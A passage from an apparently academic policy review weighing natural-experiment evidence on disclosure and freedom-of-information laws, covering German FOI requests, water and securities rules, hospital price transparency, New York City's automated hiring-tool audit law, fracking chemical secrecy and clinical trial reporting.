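Trautendorfer, Hohensinn and Hilgers (2025), in *From de jure to de facto transparency*, studied more than 100,000 requests to over 7,000 German public organisations. They did not randomise the requests, and the law varied, since Germany has a federal FOI law and its 16 states set their own rules. Bavaria has no state FOI law. The study therefore has the same selection problem as the comparisons between American states. But it covers far more requests than any of the experiments, and ordinary people made those requests through FragDenStaat, a website run by a non-profit.

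The researchers ranked the federal and state laws on six elements and compared the rankings with how often organisations responded. The elements were the right to information, coverage, exemptions, ease of access, fees and oversight. According to Trautendorfer's later summary in *Insights from Freedom of Information research* (2025), organisations responded more often where fees were low and access was easy. Exemptions and proactive disclosure duties had little or no association with response rates, and response rates were lower where oversight was stronger.

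Trautendorfer and colleagues explain the gap between law and practice by arguing that only the elements that signal an organisation's broader commitment to transparency are associated with better responses. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that low fees and easy procedures leave fewer points at which a request can stall, whatever the officials believe.

As in Wagner's audit, the study covers many requests but few sets of rules, at most 17. Its result on oversight also conflicts with Wagner's finding that counties did better in states with a strong, independent office. German states may have strengthened oversight where agencies were already doing badly. The study also doesn't show whether exact deadlines help, because its measure of ease of access combines deadlines with matters such as whether people can file anonymously. Trautendorfer and her co-authors call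 for more research on whether stricter laws cause better responses.

A companion study from 2023 used software to rate the tone of requests on the same website. Courteous requests were more likely to get a response, while Trautendorfer writes that demanding ones can provoke denial or silence. Wallach and colleagues cite a work by Cuillier and Charles Davis that similarly found friendly requests do better than threatening ones. Both findings seem to contradict the Arizona experiments, which are better evidence on whether a legal threat works because they assigned letters to agencies at random. In Germany, people chose their own tone, and someone who expects a refusal or asks for something awkward may well write more sharply. Neither the Arizona experiments nor the German data show that citing the statute politely would fail.

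### What an experiment on clauses would need

None of the experiments changed any clause of the law, so they can't show which clauses work better. The 24-point gap in the Netherlands, for example, measures the effect of a label on a letter under the same Dutch law. The effects might also shrink if everyone used the same tactic, since an office that received a threat of litigation with every request would soon learn that most of the threats were empty.

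Someone with legal authority would have to vary a clause at random to test it. A state that wanted to replace "promptly" with "within ten working days" could introduce the new deadline in stages over two years and draw lots to decide which local bodies went first. Researchers would send the same requests to all the local bodies and compare the responses from those already under the deadline with the responses from those still waiting for it. All the bodies would end up under the same rule, so the scheme would be easier to defend than one that gave some citizens weaker rights permanently.

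Such a trial would have to be large. If the deadline raised the share of requests answered in time from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 bodies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The state wouldn't have enough counties, so it would have to include towns or school districts.

For proactive disclosure, a regulator could randomly assign half the companies a template of numbered questions and the other half a general instruction to describe the same subjects. Researchers could then give the reports to outside readers, ask every reader the same factual questions about the company, and check a sample of the answers against internal records. This would be a fairer test than counting the items each report covered, because the numbered template would almost automatically produce a higher count.

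There are too few frontier developers for a useful trial that assigns a different template to each company. The regulator could instead randomise by report, so that each developer used the numbered template for some models and the general instruction for others. But a developer that had collected facts for a numbered report might reuse them in its next general one, which would cause the trial to understate the difference between the templates' effects.

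A cheaper test would also need no change in the law. Colorado's deadline combines a standard with a rule, so researchers could quote the words "reasonable time" in half of their letters and the three working days in the rest. That would show whether officials respond to exact words when the underlying duty is the same. Adding a threat of legal action to half the letters in each group would show whether an exact deadline makes a difference by itself or only when the requester seems ready to enforce it. Spáč, Pastarmadzhieva and Zagrapan (2025), in *Freedom of information and the volume of requested data*, used this kind of two-by-two design to vary the amount of data requested and the reference to FOI law.

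## Natural experiments with laws that make companies disclose

Legislatures sometimes apply a disclosure duty only to companies above a certain size, and sometimes several countries introduce the same duty in different years. Researchers can treat these differences much like random assignment and compare how companies under the duty changed with how other companies changed over the same period.

Since 1998, US drinking water suppliers with more than 500 customers have had to publish a yearly report on their water, including any violations of health standards. Smaller suppliers need only provide the report on request. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) compared suppliers above and below this threshold. After the requirement began, yearly health violations fell by 23 per 1,000 suppliers in the larger group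 and rose by 16 per 1,000 in a matched group of smaller ones. If violations among the larger suppliers would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the requirement prevented 39 violations per 1,000 of these suppliers each year.

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, including the lasting attitudes that confound comparisons of FOI laws. It fails if something else affected the groups differently at the same time as the law. Researchers can't rule that out, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the law.

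Researchers have used this kind of comparison to study five disclosure laws for companies and similar bodies:

| Law | What varied | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law of 1964 | Whether companies had to disclose at all | Companies new to the duty and companies whose duties stayed the same | Share prices |
| US drinking water law of 1996 | How suppliers had to deliver a yearly report | Suppliers above and below size limits | Recorded violations of water standards |
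| US mine-safety disclosure under the Dodd-Frank Act | Whether public safety records also had to appear in financial reports | Mines with and without an owner that files such reports | Safety citations and injuries |
| Two EU securities directives | When and how strictly countries supervised companies | Countries that adopted the directives on different dates | Ease of trading shares |
| US hospital price rule | The size of the possible fine | Hospitals with different numbers of beds | Whether hospitals posted their prices |

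Only the hospital study measures disclosure itself. The others measure what companies did or what investors paid, and a company can improve its conduct while publishing a report that nobody understands.

### A duty where there was none

Economists argued for decades about whether the US securities laws of the 1930s had helped investors. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2011) notes that the early studies often lacked a convincing comparison group. One became available in 1964, when Congress extended the duties of listed companies to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers instead of on an exchange).

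These companies now had to give their shareholders audited accounts, information before shareholder meetings, and details of the shares that insiders held and traded. According to a 2004 draft of the main study, the law left unchanged the duties of companies on the New York and American stock exchanges and of some companies in the over-the-counter market.

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that investors valued the new duty. Shares in the most affected companies earned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. The 2005 working paper reports that, from the bill's first proposal until the law took effect, these shares earned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than shares in unaffected listed companies, after adjustment for standard influences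 on returns.

A share price reflects the costs of compliance as well as the benefits, so shareholders seem to have expected the benefits to be larger. But over a longer period, something else is more likely to have helped large over-the-counter companies. The 3.5% figure is less exposed to this problem because it covers only a few weeks. It may still overstate the lasting value of disclosure. If investors had assumed the worst about companies that didn't disclose, as Milgrom's model predicts, an ordinary first report would have raised the price just by ending that suspicion.

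Greenstone and his co-authors also could not determine how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders in the same companies. A transfer from insiders to shareholders may be fair, but it would not increase their combined wealth. The researchers think disclosure made managers focus more on shareholder value, and in an article for the magazine *Regulation* (2006) they discuss whether managers had previously been pursuing other aims.

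The study is more limited as evidence about openness, because it shows that investors would pay for the whole package of duties but can't separate the audited accounts from the reports on insiders or measure how informative either was. Christensen, Hail and Leuz add that the study gives little evidence on where the benefits came from, and that a 2005 study by Brian Bushee and Leuz of a similar extension in 1999 found more mixed results. Extending the same duty may therefore not always raise share prices.

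Investors also stood to gain or lose money from the facts that the law made companies disclose. When a disclosure law protects people who don't own shares in a company, the company's share price may fall because the law is working.

### Mailing a report to customers

Above the 500-customer line for publishing, the water law had two more size limits that determined how suppliers had to deliver the report. Suppliers with 501 to 9,999 customers could put it in a local newspaper, those with 10,000 or more had to mail it to customers, and those with 100,000 or more also had to post it online. The facts in the report didn't change at these limits, so a researcher can study whether it matters how the same information reaches people.

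Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which tracks disclosure policies, they estimated that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

Those are large effects for a mailing rule, and the same two researchers later joined Jonathan Baker to test them on national data covering 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. The basic duty to publish was associated with a fall of about 33% in health violations, and the effect lasted at least the first four years. Archon Fung and his co-authors had expected it to fade, because suppliers would gain little from disclosing and no citizens' groups would press them.

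The national evidence for mailing is much weaker. Baker and colleagues compared suppliers that had to mail with similar ones that only had to publish, and found no significant difference. In a single model with all three duties, mailing reduced violations a little further and online posting had no effect. Separate comparisons found an effect for online posting and none for mailing. They conclude that disclosing at all matters more than the form the disclosure takes.

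They also describe the 33% as consistent with the Massachusetts result. The percentages are similar, but the Massachusetts estimate was for a different clause, the duty to mail. The state also had too few suppliers in each size group to separate the effect of mailing from the effects of the other duties.

The conclusion about form also needs a qualification, because the smallest suppliers, which served as the comparison group, had to give the report to anyone who asked. The 33% therefore comes from comparing reports that suppliers publish with reports that customers have to request, which differ in how the information reaches people. For drafters, this is some of the best evidence that proactive disclosure does more than a right to ask.

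Still, this result is uncertain. When Baker and colleagues dropped the suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and kept their preferred adjustment for size, they could no longer detect an effect. The larger suppliers may account for most of the effect, and violations had been falling fastest among the largest suppliers since before the law. However, tests using imaginary start dates for the law between 1994 and 1997 found no significant effects, so the two groups don't seem to have been diverging already.

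Suppliers can also reduce their recorded violations without improving the water. An earlier study that Bennear co-wrote found that some suppliers in Massachusetts timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation. Checking for this nationally would have required paper files from every supplier. Suppliers can also kill more microbes by adding more disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues did check whether suppliers had traded microbe violations for by-product violations. They found no sign of this, although by-product violations were so rare that a modest shift would have been hard to see.

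It is unclear why suppliers responded. Nearly every supplier is a monopoly in its area, half are publicly owned, and people drink only a tiny share of the water they buy, so lost sales can't explain much. Public pressure is also a less likely explanation, because suppliers' responses didn't clearly depend on their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that managers learned to run their systems better because they had to measure and report. But suppliers had already been reporting violations to the federal government for years. If managers learned something new just by compiling a report for customers, those at small suppliers should have learned it too, unless they didn't write the report until someone asked for it.

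Whatever the reason, violations may have fallen without the reports getting much better. According to the Transparency Policy Project, their scope, quality and use improved little over the years, despite expert advice.

### Repeating public records in a financial report

The mine-safety study more cleanly isolates the effect of where information is disclosed. Safety records for American mines were already public when Congress passed section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act. That section required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly companies with publicly traded shares, to include the same records in those reports. The law therefore changed only where investors would come across the records.

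Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered owners with other mines. They estimated that citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines and that injuries fell by 13%, as Woody reports in her commentary *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Labour productivity also fell, probably as a trade-off for the safety gains.

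Government inspectors issue the citations, so owners could not have produced the 11% fall simply by reporting fewer violations. The comparison between owners is weaker because mining companies that file with the SEC are likely to be larger and more visible than those that don't. Any other pressure on such companies to improve safety at that time would look like an effect of the new reports.

*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% when it announced that it had received an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $3.9 million. The drop suggests that investors had not already been reading the public safety records. Changes in mutual funds' shareholdings also suggested that investors had become more aware of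 safety.

On the four measures of openness, the clause added no new information but probably increased the use of what was already available a good deal. It also specified exactly which records had to appear and in which documents. But the safety records existed because inspectors visited mines and wrote down what they found. A clause that moves information to a better place depends on someone having already produced reliable information.

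### The same directives in different countries

If public enforcement matters, two countries with identical disclosure duties but different enforcement should get different results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) traces economists' debate about this in securities law to a 2006 study by Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, who found that investors' ability to sue helped capital markets develop while enforcement by regulators made almost no difference. Later studies contradicted the finding about regulators. In 2009, Howell Jackson and Mark Roe found that markets did better where regulators had more staff and money.

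Richer countries tend to have both larger regulators and larger stock markets, so comparing countries at one moment can't settle the question. Christensen, Hail and Leuz found a better test in two directives that every EU member had to adopt. The Market Abuse Directive dealt with insider trading and market manipulation, and the Transparency Directive with company reporting. The Transparency Directive is especially useful for studying enforcement because it hardly changed what companies had to report. It mainly added a supervisory authority in each country to review companies' financial statements regularly and act on violations.

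Countries brought the directives into force in different quarters, so for each quarter the researchers could compare countries where a directive already applied with countries where it didn't yet. They measured liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without losing money on the transaction. One sign of liquidity is the gap between the prices at which dealers sell and buy a share. If dealers sell at €10.10 and buy at €9.90, the gap is 20 cents. The 2011 paper estimates that the Market Abuse Directive improved liquidity by 14%, which would narrow that gap to about 17 cents.

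The estimates for the Transparency Directive ranged from 5% to 21%, depending on the measure. Companies' cost of raising money also fell under it, by 0.07 to 0.20 percentage points, but less reliably. These figures come from a working paper that the authors revised before a journal published it in 2016, so they are only rough.

The averages combine very different results across countries. Liquidity improved most in countries that already had a good record of carrying out regulation and implemented the new directives strictly. Countries that were weak on both counts saw no significant change. Stricter implementation helped further only in countries with good earlier regulation or a well-staffed regulator.

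The directives left each national government to write them into its own law, design the supervision and set the penalties. Regulators then had to find staff who could read accounts. Christensen, Hail and Leuz measured these choices through each regulator's legal powers, enforcement actions and staff growth, and through a survey of regulators and auditors.

Countries with weak securities regulation did not catch up, even though the EU had given them the same legal text as the other countries. This result fits the expectation that the tight budgets, slow bureaucracies and political resistance that had undermined their earlier laws might undermine the new ones too. Before the study, it was also reasonable to expect that these countries might gain the most, because they had the most room to improve.

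The evidence that liquidity rose when a directive took effect is fairly strong. Liquidity did not change significantly in the year before, and the estimated effect shrank when the researchers moved the start dates away from the true ones. However, the data run to 2009 and so include the financial crisis, which may have affected early and late adopters differently. The explanation for the differences between countries is less certain, because countries did not get strict regulators at random. Governments that hired more inspectors may also have been improving their courts or stock exchanges. Comparisons of FOI laws have the same weakness, but here the countries shared a common text, which at least rules out better wording as the explanation.

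None of this measures whether companies' reports became more informative. Investors may have traded more readily because accounts became more accurate, because they feared insiders less, or because they trusted the new supervisor.

### Raising the fine for hospitals

In January 2021 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, began requiring hospitals to publish the prices they negotiate with each insurer. The possible fine for refusing was $300 a day for every hospital. From January 2022 it became $10 per bed per day, with a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $5,500. For a hospital that broke the rule all year, the change looked like this:

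| Hospital | Possible fine in 2021 | Possible fine in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 beds or fewer | $109,500 | $109,500 |
| 100 beds | $109,500 | $365,000 |
| 550 beds or more | $109,500 | $2,007,500 |

Ji and Kong checked the websites of almost every American acute care hospital in December 2021 for *US Hospital Characteristics Associated With Price Transparency Regulation Compliance* (Ji and Kong, 2022). They repeated the check a year later and report in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties* (Kong and Ji, 2023) that the share of hospitals posting a file of negotiated prices rose from 70.4% to 87.7%.

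Most of that rise was not due to the larger fines. Each additional $500,000 in the possible yearly fine was associated with a 2.9 percentage point increase in compliance. The average hospital's possible fine rose by about $401,000, which accounts for only 13% of the improvement. By the same estimate, compliance would have risen by about 15 points at hospitals whose possible fine stayed the same. Adjusting for the number of beds raises the fines' share of the improvement to about a quarter, but with a much wider margin of error.

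Large hospitals may have been improving faster anyway, perhaps because they had better computer systems, and this is the main weakness of the comparison. The fine schedule provides a check, because the fine rose with each extra bed only between 31 and 550 beds. Larger hospitals improved more within that range, but size had no significant link with improvement below or above it. One would expect this pattern if the fines had an effect, though only 186 hospitals were above the range.

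CMS fined just two hospitals in this period, for a total of $1.2 million. More than 500 had still not posted negotiated prices at the end of 2022, so the chance of a fine was below 0.4%. At the average possible fine of $511,000, the expected cost of disobeying was about $1,900 for the year. By the decision rule for penalties, that should have persuaded almost no hospitals to comply. But hospitals couldn't know the odds in advance, and the two fines may have convinced many that more would follow. That fear would have affected hospitals of every size, so it would appear in the 15 points and not in the 13% that Kong and Ji attribute to larger fines. Their study therefore tests the effect of the penalty's size and provides little evidence about the effect of enforcing it.

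### How to count a hospital as compliant

Estimates of compliance with the hospital rule differ widely. Turquoise Health, which sells price data, put the share of hospitals with negotiated prices online at 65% in October 2022. Kong and Ji's figure two months later was 87.7%.

Studies in the wider literature disagree partly because they define compliance differently. The rule requires a computer-readable file of all services and a consumer-friendly display of 300 of them, according to *Tennessee hospital noncompliance with price transparency legislation for 8 common laboratory tests*. Both must give five kinds of price, including the cash price and the lowest and highest negotiated charges. Kong and Ji counted a hospital as compliant if it posted any file with negotiated prices for individual services, even if it offered no consumer display.

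But Turquoise Health was also counting negotiated prices, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. Kong and Ji point out that a researcher can confirm compliance by opening one file, while proving that a file doesn't exist may take a long search of a hospital's website, so less thorough searches will produce lower counts. They also suspect that some hospitals "quasi-comply" by posting prices where few people will find them but in a way a regulator would have to accept. If so, the higher figure better measures whether hospitals have posted their prices, and the lower one may be closer to what a patient experiences.

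Later accounts are less favourable. *A Policy and Regulatory Framework to Promote Care Delivery Redesign* (2025) calls compliance "dismal". *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* (2026) describes it as uneven, with fines of up to $2 million a year still in place, and suggests that it may be worse at hospitals with fewer resources. Even so, hospitals may not be publishing less than they did in 2022. CMS updated its specifications for 2024, and a hospital that fails a new format requirement may still publish more usable prices than it did before. More detailed rules give hospitals more ways to fail, so measured compliance can fall even as the public gets more information.

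Kong and Ji conclude that fines can work when they are large enough, enforcement is credible, and breaches are well defined and easy to see. The last condition directly supports stating a hospital's obligations in detail. Anyone can check whether a hospital has posted a price file, which probably helps explain why so many hospitals posted one despite so few fines.

Patients have made limited use of the published prices. In *Public Awareness and Use of Price Transparency*, a national survey of about 5,000 adults, fewer than 20% said they had ever looked up the price of a medical service before a visit, although 78% wanted stronger penalties for hospitals that hadn't published their prices. Employers and insurers may use the files more than patients do, but a count of posted files can't show whether anyone has negotiated a lower price.

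## Compliance where companies judge their own coverage and secrecy

Researchers who studied the hospital price rule knew which hospitals had to comply. But under some disclosure laws, the company decides whether the law applies to it or which facts are too sensitive to release, and usually nobody reviews that decision. Outsiders can still count disclosures, but they can't easily tell whether an omission is lawful.

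### Coverage: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

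The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 may therefore give evidence to people who could sue it.

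For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 bias audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also found few audits in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report the paper cites.

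Employers in the 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because tracking software may not score anyone and Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that definition under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

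Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, so it needs no audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule anyone. An applicant to both companies can't see the difference, and either company can change its weights at any time.

The city made its coverage clause more detailed by replacing a vague phrase with three fairly exact tests. But all three depend on facts inside the company, so the extra detail does little to help an outsider detect a breach. The new wording probably also narrowed the law, because a score can influence many decisions without being the most important factor. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

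### What an employer's silence can mean

An employer that appears to have posted nothing may have no tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, which the law allows. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know and doesn't accuse the employer of wrongdoing.

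Some of the employers that disclosed nothing were probably acting lawfully. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. These replies are weak evidence about the employers that didn't answer, since any with something to hide had good reason not to.

There is also evidence of concealment. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer posted a report with low ratios and removed it before the students began, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

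Shen and colleagues argue that a company may prefer a small fine to a larger lawsuit, and concealment would fit that argument. The maximum fine here is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The study's figures imply that 20 employers had posted at least one of the two documents, and 11 of them had posted both. Seven others had posted an audit but no notice, and they may have sent their notices by email. The remaining two had posted a notice but no audit that anyone could find. These two seem to be better evidence of a breach than employers that posted neither document, because an employer that posts one has presumably accepted that the law applies.

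Local Law 144's coverage clause is a poor way to inform people, because the public can't tell whether an employer has no tool, uses one a little, or is hiding an audit. This is true even if most employers are obeying the law. The low counts could reflect employers that the law doesn't cover, and an employer that stops relying on a tool's score has arguably reduced the risk the law was meant to address.

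### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Those who tried to complain might not have reached the department, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never did.

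The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore show that the department's checks were poor and that published audits often have defects, but they provide no information about employers that published nothing.

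In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That would be more reassuring if it had looked. It agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more carefully, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. (Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.)

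Researchers and auditors disagree about whether the law's text is to blame. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without amending the law, though investigators would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives a score.

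Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it. They would also put all audits in one public repository. This would help because Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

A drafter could also require every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short declaration of whether the law applies to it and, if not, why. Failing to file would then be a breach that anyone could see, and a false declaration would be easier to punish than a private misjudgement. The requirement would create paperwork for many employers that have nothing to disclose, so a size threshold would make sense.

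Newer state laws have only partly avoided New York's problem. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, lists six things a notice must contain. But it applies only where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers will again judge how much influence their tools have. Illinois has a much broader trigger. Since January 2026, it has required notice whenever an employer uses AI for the employment purposes the law covers, but by June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what the notice must contain.

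### Secrecy: the chemicals in fracturing fluid

Hydraulic fracturing releases oil and gas by forcing water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. More than 20 US states require well operators to list the chemicals on FracFocus, an online registry that the Ground Water Protection Council runs with the industry's support. Operators submit one form for each fracturing job. If they or their suppliers consider a chemical a trade secret, operators can usually write "proprietary" instead of its identifying number.

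*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) analysed 108,137 forms with 3.8 million chemical entries. Companies had withheld 18% of the entries as secret or unavailable, or about six of the roughly 35 entries on the average form. Nearly nine forms in ten lacked at least one chemical's identity.

The share of entries better reflects how much companies concealed, while the share of forms shows how often a neighbour of a well can get a complete list. Neither gives the number of hidden chemicals, because a single entry such as "surfactant mixture" may stand for several. Trickey and colleagues had to assume that companies listed every ingredient in some way, since nobody could check for ingredients left off the forms.

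Different state laws seemed to make little difference. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, studied 96,449 forms and found that withholding had increased since 2013 and appeared "unaffected by different legal requirements". They put the rate at 16.5%, compared with 11% in an earlier government analysis, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*

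Companies seldom had to defend a claim of secrecy. According to *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013), the registry's organisers could refuse to tell a landowner what a form left out, because they weren't subject to public records laws. The landowner could challenge the secrecy claim through the state only if the company had also sent its disclosure there.

Requiring companies to justify their secrecy claims may not be enough either. Wyoming makes companies ask the state regulator to approve these claims, yet *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports that 78% of the state's forms from 2014 to 2022 had at least one secrecy claim, compared with 86% in Texas. These figures don't show how many weak claims Wyoming's review prevented, because a company that wins approval for one ingredient may use it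 in hundreds of wells.

### A new form and a new law

Companies said they needed secrecy because a competitor could copy a product from its list of ingredients. FracFocus therefore offered a form that listed the products in the fluid separately from all the chemicals, without showing which chemicals were in which product.

In an early study, Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding was about four times lower when companies reported in this way, and they recommended the format. But companies had chosen it themselves. Only about 1% of forms used it in the version of FracFocus that ran until 2016, and the companies that submitted those forms may have been unusually willing to disclose.

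FracFocus made the two-list form the default in 2016, though operators could still choose the old one. More than half of the forms then used it, and the advantage soon disappeared:

| Forms withholding at least one ingredient | July to September 2016 | October to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Old form, with chemicals listed under each product | 93% | 85% |
| New form, with two separate lists | 76% | 88% |

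Trickey and colleagues also followed individual operators. Those that switched completely to the new form withheld something on 92% of their forms before the change and 78% afterwards. Operators that never switched went from 98% to 95%, perhaps because the updated website warned them about invalid entries. The switch may therefore have reduced withholding by about 11 percentage points at first. But these averages cover the whole period after the change, including the early months when the new form looked best, and operators chose whether to switch.

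The format may have achieved so little partly because operators don't always know what is in the products they buy. Underhill and colleagues point out that suppliers decide what is secret, while operators file the forms. Local Law 144 has a similar weakness. It puts the duty on employers, but the companies that sell the tools usually hold the data and the model. A drafter can avoid this by placing a duty on whoever has the information, or by requiring suppliers to pass it on.

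California changed the right to secrecy itself by requiring companies to report every chemical to the state, even if they claim a trade secret. The public receives the list of chemicals without links to particular products. Underhill and colleagues found secrecy claims on only eight of California's 2,253 forms from 2014 to 2022. All eight were for offshore wells or for jobs that had begun just before the law took effect.

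The selection problem can hardly explain a gap between 0.4% in California and more than 80% in the largest oil states. The new form can't explain it either. In the data Trickey and colleagues studied after the 2016 update, Virginia and California were the only states where every form used two lists, yet operators in Virginia withheld something on 49% of forms, while those in California withheld nothing on any of their 370 forms.

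This is strong evidence that a narrow exemption can get companies to name chemicals they would otherwise keep secret. It is weaker evidence that they named every chemical, because an operator could still leave an ingredient off the list. Some suppliers may also have kept their most valuable products out of California.

National trends since then depend on what is counted. This table uses Underhill and colleagues' figures, with the third row calculated from their totals. The table excludes the sand and similar grains that hold the cracks open.

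| Measure | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fracturing jobs | 27,662 | 12,797 |
| Forms with at least one secrecy claim | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| Secret entries per job, without sand and similar grains | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Total weight of secret ingredients | 728 million pounds | 2.96 billion pounds |

A campaigner could say that the weight of secret ingredients had quadrupled, and a company could say that it now kept fewer secrets per job. Both would be right. Jobs became much larger, and companies increasingly claimed secrecy for specially coated grains, which are heavy. A regulator that wants to know whether secrecy is increasing needs to choose its measure before the reports arrive. (The shares of forms are lower here than in Trickey and colleagues' study partly because Underhill and colleagues didn't count mistyped or invalid chemical numbers as secrets.)

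Konschnik and Dayalu also found that state deadlines made companies report sooner, but few companies met them unless the state gave some sign that it would enforce them. In Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*, Konschnik says companies won't make the effort if they think regulators aren't taking disclosure seriously.

### Deadlines without fines: clinical trials

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, usually within 12 months after researchers collect the final data on the trial's main outcome. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that a 2016 federal rule made fines possible. The fines can exceed $10,000 a day.

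DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at any time for 64%. Results for the median trial came 59 days after the deadline. Drug companies and other commercial sponsors complied much more often than universities. When the study appeared, the Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone.

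This is much better evidence of non-compliance than the New York figures, because sponsors have to enter in the registry the facts that determine whether a trial is covered, such as whether it tests a drug that the agency regulates. The researchers could therefore identify the trials whose results had to be reported and calculate the compliance rate among them. They couldn't show how much fines would have helped, since no group of sponsors faced a real prospect of being fined.

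Without those coverage data, the same registry can be very misleading. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, British universities had posted no results for 1,468 trials that had ended more than 13 months earlier, about 90% of the trials in the study. But only four of the 1,468 counted as breaking American law, and no British or EU law required results for the rest, so almost all of the missing results were from trials that the law did not cover.

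The figure of four was too low because the tracking tool behind the study didn't yet include trials from 2007 to 2017. A federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the duty applied to those trials too. A court can therefore greatly change the number of known violations by reinterpreting a coverage clause, even if no sponsor changes its behaviour.

Trial results can also reach the public through journal articles. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, whether or not the federal duty applied to them. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 69% had them in a journal article. An article might be enough for a doctor looking for evidence, although it may leave out outcomes that a registry entry must include.

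### Recommended content: modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has a simpler coverage test. Businesses that supply goods or services in the UK and have a yearly turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement about what they have done to prevent slavery in their operations and supply chains. Outsiders can usually find a company's turnover in its accounts, which makes it much harder for the company to argue that the duty doesn't apply.

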